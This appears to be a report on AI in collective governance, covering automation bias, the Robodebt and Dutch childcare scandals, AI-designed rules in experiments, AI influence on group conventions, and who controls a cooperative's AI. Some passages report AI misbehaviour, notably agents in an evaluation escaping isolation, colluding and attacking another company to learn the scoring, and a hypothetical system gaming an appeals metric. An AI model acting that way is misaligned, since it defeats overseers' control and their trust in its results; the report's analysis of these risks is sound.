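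A better system could weaken review by reducing people's effort as well as their skill. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 recruiters to assess job applications. Those given a better AI spent less time on each application and made less accurate assessments than those given a weaker one. This matches Aghion and Tirole's prediction that a principal checks less when her adviser improves, except that here the final decisions also became worse. Gosciak and colleagues, however, found that caseworkers with better chatbots gave more correct answers overall. Whether a better system makes decisions worse therefore seems to depend on how much accuracy it adds and how much less effort people make. Neither experiment lasted long enough to measure the effect of lost skills as well.

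### Robodebt

Governments have lost track of far simpler systems. In 2016, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, began using software nationwide to recover overpaid benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software compared the income people reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually gave a yearly total. Unless people supplied old payslips, the software spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

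Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then received benefits for six months while earning nothing. Simple division spread her income over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so it looked as if she had concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The software would calculate a debt that she did not owe.

Before Robodebt, officials investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves, and could ask employers for payslips. The new scheme removed most of that work and made recipients prove they owed nothing. At the scheme's height, Centrelink sent about 20,000 letters a week.

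Many people noticed the fault. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would not comply with the law. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in writing that the scheme was creating false debts. The same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed against these rulings nor changed the scheme, so each successful appeal corrected only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't use them.

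A Federal Court case ended the practice. With help from a legal aid service, a recipient named Deanna Amato challenged a debt of about A$2,750, which Centrelink had partly collected by taking her tax refund. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averages alone. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

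### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, people played a larger part in the individual decisions. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. De Gregorio (2023) cites the affair in *The Normative Power of Artificial Intelligence* as an example of an algorithm that led to discrimination against "non-western" groups.

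From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, a practice the country's data protection authority later found unlawful. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reported that the officials did not learn why an application had received a high score. They could therefore review a family's papers but couldn't check the reason for the score.

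The model only selected people for examination, and the worst of the harm did not depend on it. Officials and courts interpreted the benefits law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not document a small part of the required contribution might have to repay the whole year's benefit. In one investigation, officials stopped payments to hundreds of families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong.

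Here too, the people who found the problem lacked the power to fix it. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards families in that investigation and should compensate them. Managers did not act on her advice. The national ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that summer, but could only make recommendations. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, could change how the law was interpreted, but it upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years, until October 2019.

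Parents, their lawyer, two members of parliament, and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws kept pressing for the files. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had done the families unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. By then it had promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent.

### What effective review requires

Reviewers need enough time, but time alone does not ensure a good review. Nobody can check a dozen legal requirements against 55 pages in four minutes, and law students who had up to ten minutes found many defects. But the doctors had more than twelve minutes for each case and still accepted bad advice.

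Results were better mainly where reviewers had independent information. The law students could open the original papers at the cited page, and the best American judges had information that the algorithm lacked. The caseworkers had only their memory, and the Dutch officials didn't know what they were supposed to verify. An explanation from the AI system is a poor substitute for independent information if reviewers can't check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

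There is less experimental support for the importance of authority and incentives, but the two scandals are strong evidence that both matter. Taylor, Carney and Palmen each had enough time and information to find the fault. Taylor and Palmen could not stop the practice, and Carney could stop it only for the people whose appeals he heard. Their superiors had reasons not to listen, since the Australian government had already counted on the savings and Dutch politicians had demanded a hard line on fraud. An experiment that rewards every correct answer leaves out this pressure, so it probably makes reviewers look more willing to object than they would be at work.

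### From single cases to rules

Almost all of this evidence comes from decisions about one person at a time, where somebody can establish the right answer. For example, a reviewer can check whether a default judgment contains a valid sworn statement. No document can similarly show that a tariff is the right one for forty households, because that depends partly on what they want. A citation could prove that a draft complies with the statutes, but not that its drafters considered the best alternatives.

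People may therefore defer more often when they review rules. The same review of medical education reports that people defer more when an AI system's output is harder to verify. The Los Angeles experiment offers a weaker hint. The assistant saved students significant time on requirements that involved searching for particular facts, but not on the one that took the most reasoning, tracing who had owned a debt.

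Reviewing rules is easier in other respects. A group changes its rules far less often than it applies them, so it can spend an evening on a draft instead of four minutes. It can also test the draft on old cases. If Australian officials had compared averaged incomes with the payslips of a few hundred past recipients, they would have seen the false debts before sending any letters. A rule also affects many people at once, so more people have a reason to study it and object.

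A group can lose those advantages if it reviews a rule's results but never the rule itself. A cooperative's board could check every penalty against the meter log, find each calculation correct, and never ask whether the limit was too low for a family with a newborn. The Dutch courts did something similar for years when they applied the all-or-nothing reading to one family after another.

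## What happens when an AI system sets the rules for a group in an experiment?

In laboratory experiments where an AI system set the rules for a group, people usually earned more than under simple alternatives, and in one study most participants voted for the AI's rule. But hardly any of these experiments let people write or amend a rule themselves, so they are better evidence about the quality of AI-made rules than about who controls them.

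### A rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI system to divide money among the players of an online investment game. In each round, four players receive coins and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a "referee" divides it among the players. One player always receives ten coins, and the other three receive equal amounts, which are less than ten in most groups. The referee therefore has to decide how much to compensate players who started with less.

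The AI's rule competed with three rules from political philosophy:

- *Strict egalitarian*: everybody gets an equal share of the fund. A player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 of one, so contributions fell over the rounds.
- *Libertarian*: each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in. This rewards investment but preserves the inequality.
- *Liberal egalitarian*: shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players contribute, so giving two coins out of two earns as much as giving ten out of ten. The richer player then has less reason to contribute.

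Koster and colleagues collected about 4,000 sets of pilot data and trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the AI's rule until it won as many votes as possible from these imitation players. They tested the rule on new people, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. The researchers chose the objective of winning votes, and the AI system found the rule. The rule paid players roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

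New participants played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The AI's rule won 66% of the vote against the strict egalitarian rule, 61% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule, though it had no reliable lead over the liberal egalitarian rule when the starting positions were most unequal. It also won 63% of the vote against human referees, former players with about an hour's training who earned £2 for every vote.

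Participants could reject the AI's rule only by choosing the other one. They couldn't amend either rule, propose a third or refuse both. Their votes set the odds of playing the last four rounds under each rule, so if three out of four players chose the AI's rule, it had a 75% chance of being used. This removed any reason to vote strategically, but it meant that a majority could lose.

The votes had a more lasting effect on later versions of the rule, which other people would play under. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe a variant that relies entirely on this effect. It starts with a random rule, trains a better one on imitations of the people who voted, and repeats this with new voters. After about seven cycles, the result was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their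 behaviour will train the rule might try to manipulate it. They also call training on votes "a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representatives.

### A planner trained to raise earnings

In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave the AI system a different objective and gave players no vote. Four players depend on a pool of 200 units. Each round, a planner divides the pool among them, and each player decides how much of their share to keep and returns the rest. What they return grows by 40%. The pool can last indefinitely if everybody keeps 29% of their share, but any one player can earn more by keeping more. The researchers trained the AI planner, again on imitation players, to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game.

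In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, 40 under each of four planners. Dividing the pool equally usually led to its collapse. Dividing it in proportion to what each player had last returned kept more games going, but a player who once returned nothing never received anything again, and no group finished with all four players still active. Under the AI planner, total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, the best alternative, and were spread more equally among players. When a player returned nothing, the AI planner typically cut that player off for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer.

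The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated this behaviour. It divides part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned, where

share divided equally = (pool ÷ 200)²².

The planner divides only about 10% of the pool equally when the pool holds 180 units, and all of it when the pool is full. The simple rule earned players about as much as the original AI planner. A retrained planner earned them more, but their earnings were less equal. Players still rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

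Players may have preferred the simple rule partly because it was explained better. The researchers told them how it worked, but told those under the AI planner only that it aimed to make everybody as much money as possible. Even so, this is the clearest case of players getting good results without control over the rules. Given the choice, they might well have taken the simple rule and a little less money.

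Under the proportional rule, each offer depended on what the player had returned in the previous round. But the AI planner's offers were most closely related to what players returned later in the same round. Koster and colleagues interpret this as the planner coaxing the players rather than being influenced by them.

### A simulated regulator and its four voices

Mertzani and Pitt (2024), in *Requisite Social Influence in Self-Regulated Systems*, examined influence in the other direction, from the members of a group to a regulator that is still learning. The paper gives the details of the simulation in Pitt and Mertzani's lecture slides, where all the members are simulated. One hundred software agents send jobs to a shared computing service, and each round works as follows:

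1. Each member submits a job with a size and an urgency between 1 and 10.
2. The regulator chooses how many jobs to accept, and takes the most urgent first. The members whose jobs it accepts split the cost, which includes a fixed charge.
3. Each member forms an opinion from its own experience, which is its "own voice". The opinion is a level of noise, and less noise means more satisfaction. If Q is the average delay when the service accepts every job, q is the member's own delay and c is its share of the cost, then the noise is −(Q − q) ÷ c. A member whose job the regulator rejects keeps its previous opinion.
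4. The member also hears three other voices: experts who can see delay, cost and urgency across the whole system, a neighbour it trusts, and the average of twenty random members. It usually repeats the voice it pays most attention to, but picks one at random 30% of the time.
5. The hundred opinions add up to the group's collective expression. The regulator's reward is this total with the sign reversed, so it does better when the group is quieter.
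6. Both sides learn. Members pay slightly more attention to one voice and slightly less to another, and the regulator updates its estimate of how good its choice was.

The regulator learns by Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the long-run reward for each choice in each situation. After every round it corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate).

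Here α sets how fast the regulator learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives future rewards. The group's opinion affects the regulator only through the reward. When the regulator chooses, its inputs are the size and urgency of the jobs and which of them it accepted, but not anyone's opinion.

Mertzani and Pitt compared three ways for members to choose which voice to listen to. Members could favour the one closest to the experts' view, the one closest to the group's average, or the one that seemed to leave them most satisfied in the next round. Only the first two gave members influence over the regulator, which learned to accept 50 to 80 jobs and so kept the noise low.

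The members therefore gained influence partly by giving up their own opinions. When they followed the experts, the regulator was learning to satisfy a formula that the researchers had written for the experts. A member whose jobs the regulator kept rejecting could report the same satisfaction as the experts and add nothing to the noise. If the cooperative's AI system learned from complaints in this way, a year with few complaints might mean that the households were content or that they were all repeating the energy consultant's opinion.

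Members could affect how many jobs the regulator accepted, but not how it ranked jobs, what counted as its reward, or whether it stayed in charge.

Real people might also respond differently from simulated players. In their 2022 study, Koster and colleagues trained a second rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When 736 new people compared the two rules, 57% preferred the one trained on imitations of real players. When one player started richer than the other three, the second rule favoured the poorer players so heavily that the richer one soon stopped contributing, which left everybody worse off. AI agents are not a safe substitute for people either. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that the two groups reacted in opposite ways to the same warning.

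### AI agents that write their own laws

In some recent experiments, language-model agents govern themselves. Several build on GovSim, a simulated fishery that collapses if the agents catch too much. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that smaller models in the original GovSim study consistently exhausted the shared resource despite good intentions.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents in this fishery make laws. The agents choose their catches, discuss possible laws, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. Laws that pass stay in force in later rounds and can fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or exile one of them. In the harshest version, fishing cannot support all five agents.

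This experiment comes closer to the definition in *Self-governing systems* than anything Koster and colleagues tested, because the members could change their rules while the system was running. But the members were all AI agents, and they had only what Ostrom calls collective-choice powers. The researchers kept the constitutional powers, deciding what a law could do, which drafts were valid and how voting worked.

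Members can also reject a rule by leaving. *Corrupted by Reasoning* let agents choose between a group that could punish members and one that could not. Its design was based on an experiment in which people increasingly moved to the group with punishment. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) gave agents no such choice. One language model set rules for the others by adding text to their instructions, so they received each new rule as part of the description of their task. A household, by contrast, can read a new tariff and object to it before it applies.

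### How AI members change a group's conventions

Groups also follow norms that nobody proposed or voted on, and AI members can influence these without having any official role. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how such norms form among 24 language-model agents, with no people involved. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five interactions and no information that it was part of a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one letter within about fifteen rounds.

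Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. The bias appeared once agents had a history. In one test with two letters, M and Q, agents with a certain history chose M 85% of the time, while agents with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time. Checking each agent alone before it joined the group would therefore not have revealed the bias.

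Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter. Once there were enough of them, the entire group switched to that letter. The number needed varied with the model, and was higher when the group was already using a letter the model tended to favour. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25% of the group.

Critics argued that the models might just be repeating what they had read about this well-known game. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to see how groups of models behave in a standard setting, and cites the collective bias and the tipping points. The reason for this behaviour matters little to people who have to live with such agents, but behaviour learned from descriptions of a game may not carry over to less familiar situations.

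The most relevant experiment is in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each group had 24 members, with zero, three, eight, twelve or eighteen of them AI agents and the rest people. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape in writing, then each member saw what the other had written and a score for how similar the two descriptions were.

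Three agents made the group's final descriptions 8% more similar than in the all-human group, while eight made them 23% less similar and twelve made them 14.5% less similar. With eighteen agents, similarity recovered, but the group now described the shape the way the agents did. All-human groups and groups with few agents tended to describe it as something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups with eighteen agents listed triangles and squares. People in those groups also agreed less with the final description than people in groups with three agents, even though the group had converged.

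A minority of AI members changed the group's convention without taking it over. When agents made up a third of the group, people moved towards the agents' original wording more than the agents moved towards the people's. Chen and colleagues also measured who had spread the words that survived, adjusting for group size so that equal influence per member would give a score of 50%. The agents scored 61%. They had less influence over the underlying ideas until they made up half of the group.

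The agents' behaviour mattered as well as their number. When the researchers told the eight agents to stick to their own wording, the ratio of their influence on ideas to their influence on words roughly doubled, but the group agreed even less. Replacing the model with a weaker one, which was less consistent from round to round, brought agreement back up from 0.534 to 0.725 on the researchers' scale. Both models were small by current standards, so more capable agents might have a strong influence in smaller numbers, though this experiment did not test that.

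People were less willing to adopt wording from partners they believed to be AI, except in the groups with eighteen agents. Each of those groups had only six people, so the exception is uncertain. Labelling AI members might protect a group's norms, but probably only if people can see who said what. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) grouped three people with a programmed agent labelled either human or AI. Participants saw only the group's total contributions to a common fund, and their cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on the label.

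People have nothing at stake when they describe a shape, and they may defend a norm more strongly when money is involved. But the same process could affect the cooperative. If a dozen households used the same AI assistant to write their messages, and it always called evening heating "avoidable demand", the phrase could become normal long before anyone proposed a tariff that penalised evening heating.

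### Which experiments tested control

| Experiment | Members | Who made the rule | What members could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koster and colleagues, investment game | People | AI system | Choose between two finished rules |
| Koster and colleagues, common pool | People | AI system | Nothing |
| Mertzani and Pitt | Simulated members | AI regulator, within a fixed procedure | Influence one number through their opinions |
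| *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* | AI agents | The agents | Propose laws and vote on them |
| Chen and colleagues | People and AI agents | Nobody, as a convention emerged | Use different words |

None of these experiments gave people the right to change their rules and then tested whether an AI system still controlled the result. Chen and colleagues came closest because they measured whose convention prevailed, but their participants had no formal authority. Mertzani and Pitt tested influence over a regulator, but not with people.

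A proper test would give every group the same full authority over its rules and vary only who drafts them. For example, 600 people could play a common-pool game in 120 groups of five over several weeks. Before each vote, forty groups would write their own rules, forty would receive three drafts from a human consultant, and forty would receive three from an AI system. Any group could amend a draft, write its own or dismiss the drafter. The first of Koster and colleagues' common-pool experiments involved 640 people, so 600 is realistic, although several weeks of play would cost far more.

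The researchers would also need to vary the drafters' aims independently of what the members want. Suppose members say privately, before seeing any drafts, that they want to divide about 50% of the pool equally. Half of the AI drafters aim for 20% and the other half for 80%. If the groups adopt rules that average 45% and 55%, a 60-point difference in the drafters' aims has moved the rules by 10 points, or one-sixth as much. If the averages are 25% and 75%, the rules have moved by 50 points, or five-sixths as much, and the AI drafters have most of the control even though members voted freely. The same calculation for the human consultants would show whether AI drafters have more influence than people in the same position.

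Törnberg proposes comparing matched populations of AI agents under different rules, and measuring what the agents achieve separately from whether they respect the objectives and limits that people set. It would also be useful to measure these separately when an AI drafts a group's rules, because the group could earn more while losing control of the rules. Törnberg also points out that such experiments cannot establish whether the objectives are legitimate.

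Halfway through the experiment, the researchers could slow the pool's growth so that the existing rules started to fail. They could then see whether groups that had relied on an AI drafter for weeks replaced it, and whether they noticed the problem and corrected the rules as often as groups that had always written their own. This would test whether delegation makes people less able to object, which a single game of 40 rounds is too short to show.

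## Would the AI system hold the power, or the people who build and configure it?

Researchers decide what an AI drafter aims for in a laboratory, but in a housing cooperative the company that supplies the energy manager would make most of those choices, perhaps without telling anyone. If the members lost de facto control of their rules, the supplier might have gained it, and the AI system would be a tool that some people use to rule others. Or the AI system might itself hold the power, with effects that no owner chose and that even the owner has to work around.

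If people rule through the system, the rules should favour whoever configures it, and should change when the supplier gets a new owner or a new source of income. If the system itself holds the power, its influence should survive a change of owner. Suppose two cooperatives buy energy managers from rival suppliers that both built their products on the same language model. If each manager sets a tariff that favours its own supplier, the suppliers are probably in control. If the tariffs are alike regardless of what the suppliers want, the cause is more likely to be the model or the company that trained it.

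### Wiener's governing machines

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named cybernetics, discussed this question in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954). He was responding to Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed one of his earlier books in *Le Monde* in 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect data on production, markets and average human psychology and predict the most likely outcome. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player at every level and could, without violence, offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation.

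Dubarle doubted that the predictions would stay accurate, because people change the rules of the game as they react to its results. He thought the predictions could be stable only if most people were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or willingly let a privileged few decide for them. A cooperative could easily meet one of these conditions if its members didn't understand the tariff or were happy to leave it to the board and the supplier.

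Wiener thought the machine was too crude to take control of humanity. He wrote that the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use it to increase their control over everyone else. He also feared leaders who governed by methods as narrow and indifferent as a machine's. He considered bureaus, armies and corporations to be machines made of people.

Wiener's point about crudeness is out of date, because he wrote before anyone had built a good chess program that could learn. But a more capable machine is also more useful to its owners, so the danger he described may have grown. Wiener did not think owners would always get what they wanted. A few pages later he warned that a machine that learns need not make the decisions people would have made, or would accept.

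### Who configures the cooperative's AI system?

In *Self-governing systems*, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober apply Wiener's warning to groups that include AI systems. An AI system might control people directly, people might treat it as if it were a person, or outsiders might use it as a proxy to control the group's members. Members would probably find the proxy hardest to recognise, because the outsiders don't attend the group's meetings.

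In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff asks who sets an AI agent's objective, who decides which actions it may take, and who controls the records it consults to find out whether it has the authority to act. In the cooperative, the objective might be low peak demand or high income from selling power. The permissions determine whether the AI system may sell stored power, and whether it may impose a penalty without asking the board. The records might be a file on the supplier's servers that lists what the board has approved. Anyone who could edit that file could give the system more authority without a vote.

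Suppose the supplier takes 10% of whatever the cooperative earns by selling stored power to the grid. It installs an update, and the AI system starts to keep 20 kilowatt-hours in the battery for the late evening instead of 40. The system sells the other 20 at 30 cents each, and the households later buy the same amount back at 35 cents. Each day the sale brings in €6.00, of which the supplier takes €0.60, and the households spend €7.00 on replacement power. Together they lose €1.60 a day, or about €15 per flat per year, which few of them would notice. The supplier gains only €219 a year from this building, but €219,000 if it sends the same update to a thousand similar ones. The members' meeting keeps all its rights, including the right to forbid the sales, but it can't forbid them unless somebody finds out about them.

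Human employees might have objected to this change or told the members about it. Shariff argues that an agent without ambitions of its own is "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls its design, so introducing agents moves power to the people who configure them. Often nobody audits those people, because the configuration is a mixture of the supplier's defaults and individual engineers' decisions. Shariff has not tested the framework in any organisation, but the real cases fit the argument fairly well. DOGE's staff, not their software, made deletion the default at HUD, and Meta's executives narrowed the scope of their automated enforcement when they wanted to.

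The supplier may in turn depend on the company that trained the underlying model. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) examines this dependence in governments that buy models from the few companies able to train them. Each developer writes a document, often called a constitution or model specification, that sets out how its model should behave and which requests it should refuse. The buyer gets these choices along with the product. Officials may never notice that a model's defaults have influenced their decisions, whereas a state that loses access to computer chips knows that it is under pressure. The defaults can have this influence even when the model works exactly as its developer intended.

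For example, the members might vote to cut off households that don't pay, and the model might refuse to draft the rule. Many people would be glad it refused, but a company that none of the members had chosen would have made it harder for them to carry out their decision.

Developers don't have complete control either. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that buyers can change many defaults through instructions or further training, and that developers revise their documents under political and commercial pressure. Defaults matter most when the buyer lacks the skill or the authority to change them, and a group of forty households is likely to be such a buyer. A federation of cooperatives could instead adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It would still depend on a handful of companies for chips, and someone in the federation would have to decide whose values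 the model should follow.

### AI systems as centres of power

*The Digital Gorilla* argues that some AI systems are no longer just instruments and have become "de facto centers of power" alongside people, states and companies. The claim is about how these systems function in society, so it doesn't depend on whether they are conscious or count as persons. On this view, something is an actor if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. People came to treat companies and states as actors for similarly practical reasons. A market doesn't qualify, because it has no boundaries and makes no particular decision that anyone could attribute to it.

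The cooperative's AI system could eventually meet this test. After five years, households might run their washing machines when it forecasts a low price, the board might plan its meetings around the system's monthly report, and the supplier might have designed three other products to work with the system's data. Removing the system would disrupt all of them, so the supplier would have to adapt to it too. If the supplier went bankrupt and the software kept running, the households would keep following the system's forecasts.

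One objection is that having influence without aims or interests is not the same as ruling. A traffic light seems to pass the same test, since drivers organise their behaviour around it, treat a red light as a decision and cannot easily override it. But nobody thinks that traffic lights rule a city, because they carry out a plan that an engineer can change. *The Digital Gorilla* lists qualities that a traffic light lacks, such as combining information from huge numbers of people and working in ways that even its designers don't fully understand. These qualities make an AI system harder to predict, but a poorly understood instrument could have them too. The paper also accepts that companies can limit an AI system's capabilities and control its training data, and that control may pass to whoever designs, maintains and updates it.

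Still, a lack of interests could make an AI system harder to influence than a human ruler. The members can bargain with a supplier, embarrass it, sue it or take their money elsewhere because it wants something from them, but none of this works on software. If the system's owner is bankrupt or doesn't understand it, the members may have nobody they can usefully pressure. The objection is also incomplete, because people give AI agents aims, and these may be enough to make an agent work against its rules.

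### When nobody can direct the system reliably

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other during an OpenAI evaluation found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored.

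AI components can therefore work together against their rules, even when the company that built them also runs them. This is evidence against the idea that an agent without ambitions is a perfect instrument. But the agents had no recognised way to change the rules, and concentrated on defeating the scoring. In the cooperative, that would be closer to tampering with the meter log than to amending the statutes. They also seem to have wanted a passing score, not power over people, and some had been attempting tasks that a mistake had made impossible. METR, which evaluates AI models, had three investigators on site for six days. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, so the details are less certain than the overall pattern.

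A more ordinary failure could leave the cooperative with a rule that the supplier didn't want, the members didn't vote for, and the AI system has no interest in. Suppose the supplier instructs the system to reduce the number of penalties that members overturn on appeal, and the system learns to flag only households that have never appealed. Successful appeals fall from ten a year to one, and the supplier reports an improvement. But households that have appealed can now in practice exceed their share without being flagged.

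Wiener distinguished constraints, which a machine cannot change by learning, from preferences, which still allow it to behave in other ways. He warned that a learning machine without the rules of chess built in as constraints might switch without warning from playing chess to doing something else. Written instructions to a language model are closer to preferences, which is partly why a developer's document cannot guarantee what its model will do. The cooperative could add a constraint that the AI system must check every household by the same standard, but somebody would have to think of it first.

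People who do want control can also pass off what they did as an accident. If the board asked why the battery reserve had fallen, the supplier could say that the model had learned to lower it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that investigators can question an official under oath, but have no reliable way to confirm that a model's stated reasons are its real ones. Trade secrets may also prevent investigators from examining the model. A company could therefore benefit from using a system that nobody can explain.

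The cooperative could learn more by running the old and new versions of the model on last year's data, each with the old and new settings. Suppose the average evening reserves were as follows:

| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 kWh | 21 kWh |
| New model | 39 kWh | 20 kWh |

The new settings reduce the reserve by 19 kilowatt-hours with either model, while the new model reduces it by only one, so the supplier's explanation would be false. If the reserve had fallen with the new model whatever the settings, the cause would probably be the model's training, although the developer might still have intended the result. The members would need access to both versions to run this test, and they would have to write that access into the contract before any dispute arose.

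### How the answer affects the choice of safeguards

If the supplier rules through the AI system, safeguards have to restrict the supplier. The members could insist on approving any change to the system's objective or permissions. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes a legal duty for whoever deploys such a system to act in the interests of the people it affects. Shariff recommends independent audits, so that the people who configure an agent are not the only ones who check it.

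These measures would help much less if the supplier couldn't direct the system reliably. An honest supplier could publish its target for successful appeals and get the members' approval, and the system could still learn to penalise only those who never appeal. The members would need to test what the system does, whatever its settings are, and build in limits that it can't learn to evade.

Some safeguards against one danger make another worse. A model that follows its operator's instructions more reliably is less likely to produce rules that nobody chose, but it is also more useful to a supplier that wants to exploit its customers. An emergency switch that only the supplier can use has the same drawback. Giving each cooperative its own adapted model would take power away from suppliers, but could leave many small groups with systems they lack the skill to test.

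| Safeguard | If the supplier rules through the system | If everybody depends on the system | If nobody can direct it reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members approve changes to its settings | Helps, if they understand the changes | Helps little | Helps little, because its behaviour may not follow its settings |
| The supplier has a legal duty to the households | Helps, if they can prove a breach | Helps little | Helps little, because an honest supplier can fail too |
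| The model obeys its operator more reliably | Makes things worse if the supplier is the operator | Helps little | Helps |
| The members can switch to a different system | Helps | Helps, if they have practised | Helps, unless the new system has the same fault |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect institutions to depend more on AI providers as they depend less on citizens, a shift the gradual disempowerment thesis also predicts. A supplier that controls its product today could then become hard to replace, even if nobody there still understood how the product worked. The cooperative would do better to negotiate access to its settings, its data and old versions of the model before signing the contract, while the supplier still needs its business.

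## Could rules made or enforced by AI be legitimate?

Even if the members of the housing cooperative get everything they want into the supplier's contract, they might still wonder why they should obey a rule that software wrote. A rule-maker is legitimate if it has the right to rule. On most accounts, a rule that an AI system drafted can be legitimate if people adopted it freely and can repeal it. An AI system that decides or enforces rules needs a mandate that people can understand, limit and withdraw. Even a system that does the job better than people needs this mandate, though its ability is a reason to consider giving it one.

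### The right to rule and belief in it

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a rule-maker has the right to rule. Many social scientists study legitimacy in this sense, following Max Weber, who thought every system of authority rested on such a belief. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object that the belief can be wrong. Volkswagen and Enron seemed upstanding until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think people are especially likely to misjudge automated systems because software seems objective, its owners often keep its workings secret, and people rarely question institutions they deal with every day.

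They also borrow the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who holds power, how they use it and what they use it for. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency are about how someone uses power, while legitimacy is about who is entitled to it. Although you might manage a friend's savings far better than she does, you wouldn't be entitled to take over her bank account.

A ruler without this entitlement can still be justified in doing some things. Stone and Mittelstadt's example is apartheid South Africa, an illegitimate regime that had good reason to enforce its laws against murder. Similarly, an AI system that had no right to punish households might still be justified in cutting the power to a flat whose wiring was about to catch fire.

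Stone and Mittelstadt assume that existing legitimate powers, such as an employer's right to hire, remain legitimate when software helps to exercise them. But they think a power needs a new justification when automation changes it or gives somebody new a role in exercising it. For example, when American courts used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over who stayed in jail before trial. In the cooperative, the statutes authorize the board to impose penalties, but they don't authorize the supplier to choose the threshold for reporting a household to the board.

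### Consent

Pitt, Mertzani and Ober say in *Self-governing systems* that self-government is based on consent, which must be informed, meaningful and revocable. Members must understand what they are committing to and what they can expect of others. They must take some active part in the group and get some benefit in return. They must also be able to leave at will, which distinguishes a voluntary association from indentured servitude.

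An AI system that only drafts rules passes this test most easily. Households that vote for a tariff consent to it, and they can understand it without knowing how the software produced it. But their consent would not be informed if the system's forecasts of their bills were misleading.

If the AI system could reset the tariff every month, households would be consenting to rules that nobody had written yet. They could know the limits, such as a maximum price, but not the rules. With enforcement, the main difficulty is letting households withdraw their consent. A rule would be useless if they could do so after breaking it, so they have to be able to leave beforehand, but leaving the cooperative means giving up their home.

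Stone and Mittelstadt point out that consent is voluntary only if people have reasonable alternatives, and poorer people usually have fewer. A family that could afford to move might therefore have consented to the AI system's penalties, while the family next door had not. They conclude that consent can, at best, justify only low-stakes automated decisions.

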